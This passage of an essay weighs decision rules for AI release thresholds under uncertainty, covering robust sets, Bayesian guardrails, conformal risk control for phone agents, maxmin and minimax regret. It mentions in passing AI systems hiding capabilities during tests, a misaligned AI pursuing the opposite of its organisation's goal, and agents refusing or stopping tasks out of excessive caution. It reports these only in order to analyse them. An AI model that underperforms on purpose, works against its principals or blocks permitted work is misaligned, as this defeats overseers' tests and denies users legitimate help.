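Someone has to choose the size of each of these sets. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known and say that engineers can tune it to trade performance against robustness if it isn't. Chen and colleagues show that the true share of contamination can't be identified from training data. They choose ε by testing their models on held-out data, for example from other parts of the same region. This is reasonable for an ordinary prediction problem, where a poor choice produces larger errors, but a developer can't tune the radius against catastrophes that haven't happened.

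In the example, the worst-case probability of $1 billion in harm is exactly 0.1% when the radius is 0.00056 nats, an average movement of $226,000, a largest movement of $481 million or 0.072% contamination. A regulator who picks a radius above or below these values therefore decides the case, perhaps without noticing. It would be more transparent for the developer to calculate the radius at which the decision changes and then argue that the true distribution is within that radius. The argument is easiest to follow with contamination, because the developer must then defend the plain claim that the chance of a $1 billion loss from something missing in the analysis is below 0.072%.

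### Conservative Bayesian inference

A long period without accidents is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on what one believed beforehand. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the analyst states a complete prior distribution for the unknown probability of failure and updates it with the data. Few people can justify every detail of such a prior. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software. The analyst states only a few beliefs, and of all the priors that fit them, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the update.

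Let X be the unknown probability of failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The analyst is confident with probability θ that X is at most ε, a design goal stricter than the required level p. After n trials without failure, the confidence that X is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

The worst prior puts the probability θ on ε, where a clean record is least likely among the values that meet the goal. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, where a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable values. A prior that puts the doubt on a much higher failure rate gives a more optimistic result, even though it looks more pessimistic. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure (θ) that the yearly probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000 (ε), and requires 1 in 1,000 (p). After 100 years without a catastrophe, the analyst's confidence rises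 to nearly 100% if the doubt was on a rate of 1 in 10, but only to 90.8% if it was just above 1 in 1,000.

Autonomous vehicles are a natural application because their makers collect many test miles. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues later revisited this question with conservative Bayesian inference and found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design already gives strong reasons to expect safety.

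Suppose the design goal is a death rate one-tenth that of human drivers. Under the formula, an analyst who is 90% sure that the vehicle meets this goal needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An analyst who is 50% sure needs about 300 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation, and one who is 10% sure needs about 524 million.

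For the hypothetical release, the analyst who is 90% sure that the stricter goal is met needs about 830 years without a $1 billion loss to be 95% confident that the tolerance is met. If the regulator asks only that the probability of such a loss in the coming year, averaged over the analyst's remaining uncertainty, is at most 1 in 1,000, then 44 years without a loss are enough, even under the worst prior for that requirement. That prior puts the remaining 10% probability on a loss rate of about 2.3% a year, which is high enough to raise the average noticeably and low enough that 44 years without a loss would be unsurprising.

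Even 44 years is far longer than any AI model stays in use. The calculation also assumes a constant probability of failure, which is doubtful when attackers learn how to misuse a system. The method is more useful for frequent, less serious failures, where developers can collect thousands of trials in a few days.

### Judging an action by the most pessimistic plausible theory

The same idea can apply to individual actions of a running AI system. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high. Different theories of how the world works give different probabilities, so the guardrail uses the highest probability from any theory that is still plausible given the data.

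To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them by their current probability. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a fraction κ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.01% |
| B | 25% | 0.05% |
| C | 5% | 2% |

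Theory C has 5% of the combined total. If κ is 10%, the guardrail excludes C, uses B's 0.05% as the worst case, and allows the action under a tolerance of 0.1%. If κ is 5% or less, the worst case is C's 2% and the guardrail blocks the action. The weighted average over all three theories is 0.12%, which also exceeds the tolerance. So using the worst plausible theory can be less cautious than averaging if the cut-off removes an unlikely theory that predicts serious danger.

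Bengio and colleagues prove that if κ is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability in the set is at least as high as the true one at every step. If that prior is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, κ has to be below 1 in 20,000, so the set may contain some very unlikely theories. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't among those considered.

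Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an artificial game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and learns how much reward each one gives. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. With κ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rarely blocked anything when κ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some theories that fit all the data may still imply that harmless actions are dangerous.

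The game also shows the difference between a limit per action and a limit per year. If each action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%. An agent that takes a million independent actions a year would need a limit of about 1 in a billion per action to keep the yearly probability of an explosion below 1 in 1,000.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the guardrail further. A model trained only for prediction estimates the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more. For each case, the guardrail uses a single estimate that already averages over theories, and it is cautious because the permitted rise is set low.

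For rare harms, a rise in the log-odds measures a relative increase in risk. Going from 1 in a million to 2 in a million raises the log-odds by about 0.69, and so does going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, although the second change adds a thousand times as much risk. A tolerance like the one in the example limits the absolute increase, so a developer would have to use the risk without the release to convert between relative and absolute increases.

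The proposal assumes that withholding is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Their safety argument is also relative to what the model could infer from its data. They leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and this is the main difficulty with the harms that release thresholds cover.

### Conformal risk control

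Conformal risk control uses a set of past cases, the calibration set, to choose a cut-off with a guaranteed average error rate, without needing a theory of how harm arises. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or keystroke, a separate model gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below the cut-off, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system asks the user, tells the agent to reconsider or stops the task.

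The calibration set consists of n actions that people or a program have labelled as harmful or harmless. The cut-off is the highest score for which

(number of harmful actions that would go ahead + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,075 actions and a tolerance of 5%, up to 52 harmful actions in the calibration set may go ahead. If the risk model's scores are poor, the cut-off adjusts so that the system stops more actions to meet the same tolerance.

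The guarantee requires that new actions are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the combined actions is equally likely. The expected share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out is then at most α. The share of harmful actions among those carried out can be higher, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as a limit on that share. If α is 1% and the system allows half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions carried out may be harmful.

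On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, 4.4% of steps were harmful under CORA, compared with 3.6% under AutoGLM, an unprotected agent. But CORA handled 80% of the tasks correctly and AutoGLM only 44%. GPT-5 had a harm rate of 0.4%, with 38% of tasks handled correctly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to extreme caution or to stopping early. On a separate public benchmark, CORA flagged 76% of the unsafe cases and also 54% of the safe ones.

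Phones change constantly, so deployment rarely matches the calibration data. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration examples from apps that are more common in use. This can correct for a different mix of familiar apps, but it can't supply examples from apps the calibration set lacks or of attacks nobody has tried yet.

The calibration set also has to be very large for rare harms. Even if it contains no harmful actions, the formula requires at least 999 cases for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and almost a billion for 1 in a billion. An agent can produce this many taps, but a release threshold applies to the harm from a whole release over a year, and no developer has 999 comparable releases.

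## The case for and against deciding by the worst distribution

Whichever ambiguity set a developer uses, a robust threshold lets one member of it decide the case. The argument for doing this comes from decision theory and has four premises:

1. The evidence about the harm does not single out one probability distribution.
2. A decision-maker who has no good grounds for choosing one distribution may decline to choose.
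3. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that the evidence allows.
4. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, the decision-maker should judge a release by the distribution in the set under which it does worst.

Together, these premises support the robust threshold. Few people would claim that the evidence on the most capable AI systems points to a single distribution. Critics have attacked the other three premises, mostly in economics and political philosophy.

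### Wald's rule and the axioms behind it

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald set out the rule of choosing the decision whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. He thought this generally reasonable when the experimenter doesn't know the prior distribution or when none exists. Statisticians call the rule minimax when they count losses and maximin when they count gains.

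Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived a rule of this kind from conditions on a person's preferences. (Their working paper appeared in a journal in 1989.) The outcome of each option depends on an unknown state of the world, and a person can mix two options, for example by taking half of each. The conditions are:

- The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are consistent: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
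- An option that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is still better than B after mixing in a small enough share of C, and C is still worse than B after mixing in a small enough share of A.
- Mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers.
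- If two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- The person is not indifferent between all options.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets the first five conditions ranks options as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. If the person also meets the last condition, only one such set fits their preferences.

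The preference for mixtures separates this theorem from the standard theory. Suppose criminals will use one of two attack methods, and a developer can protect each user against only one of them. Protecting everyone against the same method stops all the attacks if the criminals use that method and none if they use the other. Protecting half of the users against each method stops half of the attacks either way. A developer who thinks the two methods equally likely expects to stop half of the attacks under all three plans, so splitting the protection gains nothing. A developer who finds the first two plans equally good but strictly prefers to split therefore can't be relying on a single distribution.

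This preference violates the standard theory, which requires that two equally good options remain equally good after each is mixed with the same third option. Mixing the first plan half and half with the second produces the split, and mixing the second plan with itself leaves it unchanged, so the split can be no better than the second plan. Gilboa and Schmeidler apply the requirement only when the third option is a sure outcome, which can't hedge against anything.

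The theorem shows that judging options by their worst distribution is coherent, but it doesn't specify which distributions a developer should include. Someone who meets all the conditions might act on a set much smaller or larger than the mean-variance set. Nehring (2016) adds that formal reasoning from a person's choices can't by itself establish what lies behind them. The claim that the ambiguity set contains the distributions the evidence allows therefore needs support from the evidence, because it doesn't follow from the axioms.

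### Whether a single distribution is always available

Many Bayesians deny that anyone needs a set of distributions. Sunstein (2024) reports in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the economist Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they had a numerical probability for every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. On this view, a developer who refuses the release in our example acts as if the probability of $1 billion in harm were above 0.1%, and might as well defend that number openly.

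Sunstein, a legal scholar, replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, about cars and strangers for instance, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would be odd to act on the answer.

The Bayesian position would be stronger if some neutral method turned limited knowledge into one distribution. The best-known candidate is the principle of maximum entropy, which Perakis and Roels applied to deciding how much stock to order. Among the distributions that fit the known facts, it picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a given mean and standard deviation, this is the normal distribution if harm can be negative, which puts the probability of $1 billion in harm in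 the example at about 10⁻⁸⁷. The principle is meant to add as little as possible to what the developer knows, but here it makes the developer practically certain that the catastrophe won't happen.

If harm cannot be negative and we know only its mean, the principle gives an exponential distribution, under which the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, but in the example the standard deviation is five times the mean. For nonnegative harm with a standard deviation above its mean, the principle gives no distribution.

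Adding a chance of about 2.4 in 10 million of harm around $100 billion to the exponential distribution raises its standard deviation from $10 million to about $50 million and changes almost nothing else. A larger and rarer catastrophe would raise the standard deviation by the same amount while changing the distribution even less. The entropy can therefore get as close as one likes to that of the exponential distribution but never reach it, so no distribution has the highest entropy. As the catastrophe becomes larger and rarer, the probability of $1 billion or more in harm shrinks towards 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, although the standard deviation stays at $50 million.

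The answer also depends on whether the developer applies the principle to harm in dollars or to its logarithm. Fixing the mean and variance of the logarithm gives a lognormal distribution of harm. With parameters that match the example, the probability of $1 billion in harm is then 0.028%, more than 80 orders of magnitude above the figure from the normal distribution. Not knowing the shape of the distribution gives the developer no reason to prefer dollars.

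A Bayesian can accept all this and reply that probabilities should come from judgement instead of a formula. The developer could, for example, divide its confidence between the lognormal distribution and the worst distribution in the mean-variance set, under which the probability is 0.254%. The weighted average then meets the 0.1% tolerance as long as the worst distribution gets less than about 32% of the weight. The robust rule would refuse the release even if the right weight for that distribution were one in a million. If the developer can give good reasons for a weight well below 32%, averaging is the better rule.

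Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who sharply criticize ambiguity aversion, concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methodology doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Two developers could therefore assign weights of 5% and 50% to the same distribution of harm, both follow every rule of Bayesian reasoning, and reach opposite decisions about the same release.

Complete ignorance is rare too. Sunstein expects that regulators can usually put bounds on a probability, such as 1% and 5%, even when they can't say more. Such a range is an ambiguity set, and it affects the decision only if the tolerance falls inside it. A system in that range would pass with a tolerance of 10% and fail with a tolerance of 0.5%, whichever probability was right.

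### Plans that change when information arrives

Using a set of distributions to make decisions can cause problems when information arrives in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts ambiguity aversion as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call irrational, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

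Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, illustrates this with an urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 others, each red or yellow in an unknown mix. In one version, a yellow ball wins $10. If the ball is not yellow, you guess whether it is black or red, and a correct guess wins $10. Before the draw, you plan to guess red, because that plan wins with any of the 80 red or yellow balls and is worth $6.67 on average whatever the mix. A plan to guess black could win with as few as 40 balls, so it guarantees an average of only $3.33.

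Someone now tells you that the ball is not yellow. The urn may hold no red balls, so the lowest possible chance of red is zero, while the chance of black is at least one third. Black is now the better guess when judged by the worst distribution, so you switch. You have made the choice you rejected at the start and halved your guaranteed average win. If you had foreseen this, you would have paid up to $3.33 not to hear about the colour.

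You could instead decide to stick to your plan. But suppose a second player has no prize for yellow. That player plans to guess black, because a bet on red alone has no guaranteed chance of winning. Once you both hear that the ball isn't yellow, you know the same facts and face the same prizes but guess differently. If you paid extra for the yellow prize, your guess depends on money you have already spent.

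A robust release threshold can have the same problem. Suppose a developer has established that the probability of exceeding the harm limit is 0.08%, which is within the tolerance of 0.1%. It then considers a new test that the system has a 50% chance of passing, but nobody knows how the result relates to the harm. All of the risk might lie in the cases where the system fails, or in the cases where it passes, because a dangerous system can hide its capabilities. After either result, the highest possible probability of exceeding the limit would be 0.16%, so the developer would have to withhold a system that it would have released without the test.

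One remedy is to fix the response to the test in advance. The policy "release whatever the result" has a 0.08% probability of exceeding the limit, so a regulator who judges whole policies can approve it. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed a general version, in which people update their sets of distributions in whatever way keeps them to the original plan. In the urn game, that means discarding every mix with fewer than 20 red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing the player has learned rules those mixes out. This objection is less damaging for a regulator, who can be bound by a policy announced in advance without having to rule out distributions that the evidence leaves open. Developers would also no longer have a reason to avoid tests.

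Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that people avoid unknown odds out of habit. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, and people carry their caution over to experiments in which nobody can rig anything. They accept that caution is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds. That applies to part of the harm from AI, because criminals look for the weakest point in a system's safeguards, but it doesn't apply to accidents, which involve no opponent. Most criminals also want money, and the most profitable attack may not be the most damaging.

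### Separating belief from caution

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that a larger ambiguity set can mean that the decision-maker has less information, or that the decision-maker is more cautious about the same information. If a regulator and a developer propose different sets for a release, an outsider can't tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about how careful to be. This makes it hard to check the premise that the set contains the distributions the evidence allows.

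Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) separate the two in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*. The decision-maker gives each distribution a weight, which expresses belief. A curved function then makes bad distributions count for more than their weight, and its curvature expresses caution. Their general formula for the value of an option is

w₁φ(U₁) + w₂φ(U₂) + …,

where U₁ is the expected utility of the option under the first distribution, w₁ is the weight of that distribution, and φ is the curved function. If φ is a straight line, the rule is an ordinary average. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule approaches the worst case among all distributions with a positive weight.

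For a threshold, one simple choice of φ raises each distribution's probability of reaching the limit to a power k. The developer then averages the results, takes the k-th root and compares it with the tolerance. Suppose the lognormal distribution (0.028%) has a weight of 90% and the worst distribution (0.254%) a weight of 10%.

| Caution (k) | Adjusted probability of $1 billion in harm | Decision at a tolerance of 0.1% |
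|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.050% | Release |
| 2 | 0.085% | Release |
| 3 | 0.119% | Withhold |
| 10 | 0.202% | Withhold |
| Without limit | 0.254% | Withhold |

New evidence would change the weights, and a change in public attitudes would change k, so the regulator and the developer can see whether they disagree about the weights or about k. But someone has to state the weights, which is the judgement decision-makers were supposed to be able to avoid. Bariletto and colleagues derive such weights from data when they train prediction models, but a developer can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

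The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one nominal distribution instead. Every other distribution may count against the decision, but with a penalty that grows with its distance from the nominal one. For a threshold, the quantity to compare with the tolerance is

the largest value of Q(H ≥ ℓ) − θD(Q, P), over all distributions Q.

Here P is the nominal distribution, D is the distance in nats (the relative entropy from the previous section), and θ sets the size of the penalty. If p₀ is the nominal probability of reaching the limit, this largest value is θ ln(1 + p₀(e^(1/θ) − 1)).

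When P is the lognormal distribution and θ = 0.5, the worst distribution after the penalty gives a 0.204% probability of $1 billion in harm. It lies about 0.0023 nats from P, so the penalty is 0.116 percentage points. Subtracting it leaves 0.088%, and the release passes. Lowering θ to 0.4 raises the result to 0.123%, and the release fails. Bariletto and colleagues point out that the maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the ambiguity set and infinite outside it.

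A gradual penalty removes the sharp boundary between distributions that count fully and those that don't count at all. Unlike the smooth model, it doesn't separate belief from caution, since a low θ can reflect either distrust of the nominal distribution or a strong dislike of error. A choice of θ is also as hard to justify as the radius of a set, and in the example the decision changes at a θ of about 0.46.

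### How much weight a remote possibility should get

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) attacked the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people choosing principles for a just society would follow maximin. Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome in Chicago is death, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay, however unlikely a crash may be. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi objected that behaviour shouldn't depend entirely on a bad outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

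Harsanyi's example is about judging a choice by its worst outcome, whereas a robust threshold uses the worst distribution in a set. Suppose death has a value of 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100, and the chance of a crash is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Under the worst distribution, the Chicago job has an expected value of 99.9999, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule recommends the flight. It would recommend New York only if the set included a crash probability above 10%. In the release example, the rule likewise assigns $1 billion in harm a probability of 0.254% rather than treating it as certain.

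Part of the complaint still holds despite this reply. The rule limits how probable the catastrophe can be under each distribution, but does not account for how plausible each distribution is. A single distribution can therefore be enough to fail a system even if experts can barely imagine it being true. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving out distributions with very little support, or by using one of the gradual versions above.

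Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but thought this happens only where maximising expected utility would lead to decisions that are as good or almost as good. Where the two rules differ greatly, he thought maximin was always the unreasonable one. This assumes that the probabilities used to calculate expected utility are reasonable, which is in doubt for a new AI system. His examples are persuasive partly because airlines have excellent records of crashes, from which the probabilities can be estimated.

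The severity of the harm may also be a poor reason for using the worst distribution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which means giving extra attention to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the Precautionary Principle, the idea that regulators should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it.

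A regulator who finds a $1 billion loss especially alarming can account for that by applying a lower tolerance to the best estimate. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, for instance, the example fails even under the lognormal distribution. Severity justifies the lower tolerance, while poor evidence justifies considering several distributions. A regulator who does both because the harm is severe counts severity twice.

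### Conditions for using maximin in regulation

Rawls himself thought that maximin was suitable only in special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these into a version of the Precautionary Principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). As Sunstein describes it, regulators should act to avoid the worst case if:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
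- the other options could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, not merely conceivable. He illustrates the idea with two gambles whose odds are unknown. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. The extra $50 isn't worth the danger. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle captures what precaution means, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better.

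For a dangerous AI system, the probabilities may well be unreliable and the worst outcomes unacceptable. The condition that society gives up little by forgoing the system's benefits is harder to meet. Society loses little by waiting if an existing model can already do most of what the new one offers, but it may lose a great deal if the new model would speed up medical research.

Sunstein argues that advice to take precautions is trivial when they require giving up almost nothing, and that in real disputes they usually require giving up a lot. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate very large gains in money, health and safety. In one of his examples, allowing a technology rather than banning it would bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires the ban, even though society could easily bear the loss.

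When a society faces many dangers, maximin can also misdirect its spending. Sunstein imagines a society with dozens of potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of occurring. Each would be expensive to prevent. Under maximin, the society spends its money on the catastrophes first and may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen. A release rule has a similar flaw if it is based only on the harm a system might cause and leaves out the harms it might prevent.

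Sunstein doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon maximin. He rejects the common objection that it requires infinite risk aversion, because that objection assumes known probabilities. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He supports strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

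A month earlier, the legal website Lawfare published a more direct case for maximin in AI regulation. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) responds to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he thinks governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

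He also argues that the estimates have some basis. Experts can separately estimate how likely it is that AI will surpass human abilities, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that humanity would then die out, and multiply the three probabilities to get an overall estimate. They can also look for precedents for each step. For example, existing systems have pursued unintended goals, and invasive species have driven native ones to extinction.

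If each of the three steps had a probability between 10% and 50%, given the steps before it, the probability of all three would lie between 0.1% and 12.5%. A robust rule would use 12.5%. The precedents help show that the danger is realistic, as Gardiner requires, but they do little to narrow this range.

Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. A 10% chance of extinction would justify expensive precautions under ordinary expected-value reasoning, so anyone who accepts that figure hardly needs maximin. Maximin makes a difference when a minority of credible experts see a serious danger but the average estimate is below the risk threshold, a case that Tokson's appeal to the majority doesn't cover.

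He also has milder measures in mind than withholding a system. His example is California's proposed SB 1047, which he describes as imposing basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. Such requirements leave most of a system's benefits intact, so they come fairly close to meeting the condition that society gives up little. Withholding a system gives up all of its benefits, and Gardiner's conditions support that only if the benefits are small or people can get them in some other way.

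## Rules that also count the cost of withholding a system

A withheld system always stays within a risk threshold, however much good it would have done. To account for the lost benefits, a developer needs a rule that compares releasing the system with withholding it.

Suppose the evidence leaves two possible distributions, one benign and one bad. The table gives the expected net benefit to society under each, in millions of dollars.

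| Option | Benign distribution | Bad distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 40 | −120 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

If the developer knew the probability of the bad distribution, it could decide by calculating the expected value of release, which is positive when that probability is below 25%. Without that probability, the decision depends on which rule the developer uses.

Under maxmin, the developer compares the lowest value in each row, −120 and 0, and withholds. The 40 plays no part.

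The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people should consider the best case as well as the worst. Under his rule, the developer gives the worst case a weight η between 0 and 1 and the best case the remaining weight. Release then scores 40(1 − η) − 120η, or 40 − 160η, and withholding scores 0, so the developer releases if η is below one quarter. The weight expresses the developer's caution, not the probability of the bad distribution, although the cut-off for that probability is also one quarter.

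Under minimax regret, a developer chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Releasing has a regret of 120 if the bad distribution is right, and withholding has a regret of 40 if the benign one is right. A developer who must either release the system fully or withhold it therefore withholds it.

The answer changes if the developer can choose to give access to only a share x of users, with gains and losses proportional to x. The regret is then 40(1 − x) under the benign distribution and 120x under the bad one. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at x = 1/4, where both are 30. For a possible gain G and a possible loss L, the share that minimizes the maximum regret is G/(G + L). Hurwicz's rule never leads to a partial release here, because the score of a share x is x(40 − 160η), which is highest when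 either everyone or no one has access.

Losses may not be proportional to the share of users with access. If a single criminal with access could do all the damage, releasing the system to any share of users that might include this person would risk the full loss of 120. Minimax regret would then favour withholding again.

### When withholding has a worst case of its own

The zeros in the second row are correct only if withholding the system can do no harm. But there could be a third distribution, under which attackers exploit software flaws that the system would have helped to find and repair.

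| Option | Benign | Bad | System needed for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 40 | −120 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −150 |

The worst case is now −120 for release and −150 for withholding, so under maxmin the developer releases. The largest regrets are also 120 and 150, so minimax regret gives the same answer. Hurwicz's rule favors release at every weight because both its best and worst cases are better. If partial release is possible, maxmin and minimax regret both lead to a release share of five ninths, which limits the loss to about 67 under every distribution.

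The ambiguity set therefore has to include the distributions under which each option does badly. A regulator who collects only scenarios of harm from release will conclude that withholding is better, and a developer who collects only scenarios of lost benefits will conclude that release is better. The loss of 150 needs as much evidence as the loss of 120. If the developer can still release the system later, the figure of 150 should also be the loss from the delay.

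Precautions have had harmful side effects. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals. Substitutes could also cost many times as much as CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The switch may also have replaced one environmental risk with another. CFCs had little net effect on global warming because they destroyed ozone, which also warms the planet. The substitutes have a smaller direct warming effect but no such offset.

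### Minimax regret and the options on the menu

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. The economist Charles Manski later applied it to a planner who must choose a treatment for a population but knows only upper and lower bounds on its effect. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2023) reports Manski's finding that if the treatment might either help or harm, a planner who follows minimax regret treats a random part of the population. The release to a quarter of users is an example.

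D'Adamo studies planners who choose recipients by their characteristics instead of at random. A developer could likewise decide separately about each group of users. For a yes-or-no decision, minimax regret favours giving a group access if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Vetted security researchers would receive access if it could bring a gain of 40 or a loss of 20, while the general public, with a possible loss of 120, would not. Under maxmin, neither group would receive access, because granting it to either could lead to a loss.

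Under minimax regret, the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses, a well-known fault that Herman Chernoff criticised in 1954. Suppose the developer in the original two-distribution example could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run it without safeguards.

| Option | Benign | Bad | Largest regret without the third option | Largest regret with it |
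|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | 40 | −120 | 120 | 120 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 40 | 130 |
| Publish the weights | 130 | −200 | – | 200 |

Publishing has the largest regret, so the developer rejects it. But its possible gain of 130 raises the regret of withholding from 40 to 130. Release with safeguards then becomes a better choice than withholding, even though the outcomes of either option have not changed. If the developer can release the safeguarded version to only a share of users, adding the option to publish raises the best share from 25% to 81%.

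Under minimax regret, an option's score depends on the other options on the list, so a company that wants permission to release a system could improve its chances by also proposing a more reckless option. Maxmin and Hurwicz's rule don't allow this, because they score each option independently of the others. A regulator who uses minimax regret should fix the list of options before hearing applications, and would still have to justify what is on it.

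### Best and worst cases when an AI's alignment is unknown

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) apply Hurwicz's rule to an organisation that lets an AI system choose who receives a treatment. Each treated person counts as +1 if the treatment helps them and −1 if it harms them, and each untreated person counts as 0. The organisation knows what share of each group would benefit, but not how well the available data predict which people would. It also doesn't know whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the organisation's goal, or misaligned, meaning that it pursues the opposite.

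In one of their examples, 4 in 9 people would benefit from treatment, so in a group of 900, 400 would benefit and 500 would be harmed. Suppose the AI may use any data but must treat exactly 400 people. At best it treats the 400 who would benefit and scores +400, and at worst it treats 400 who would be harmed and scores −400. The quota limits the harm, because without it a misaligned AI could treat all 500 people who would be harmed.

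Fudenberg and Liang prove that if the AI's data are unrestricted, each point gained in the best case means a point lost in the worst case. The organisation should then use the AI only if it gives the worst case a weight below one half. Changing the quota alters how much the organisation stands to gain and lose but doesn't improve the ratio of gain to loss.

Restricting the data can improve the plan. Suppose the organisation removes or blurs some of the data so that at least a third of the people in any subgroup the AI can identify would benefit, and also lowers the quota to 150. In the best case all 150 benefit, and in the worst case 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a score of −50. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the restricted plan scores +25, compared with −100 for the plan with unrestricted data. The restricted plan is better than not using the AI for any worst-case weight below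 three quarters.

Under the best restriction, in groups where the treatment usually fails, the organisation lets the AI use data that reveal who would clearly benefit but may limit data that reveal who would clearly be harmed. The reverse applies in groups where the treatment usually works. As the organisation becomes more cautious, it first stops using the AI in groups where the share who would benefit is furthest from one half. With three age groups, in which 44%, 70% and 10% would benefit, it would withdraw the AI from the 10% group first and the 44% group last.

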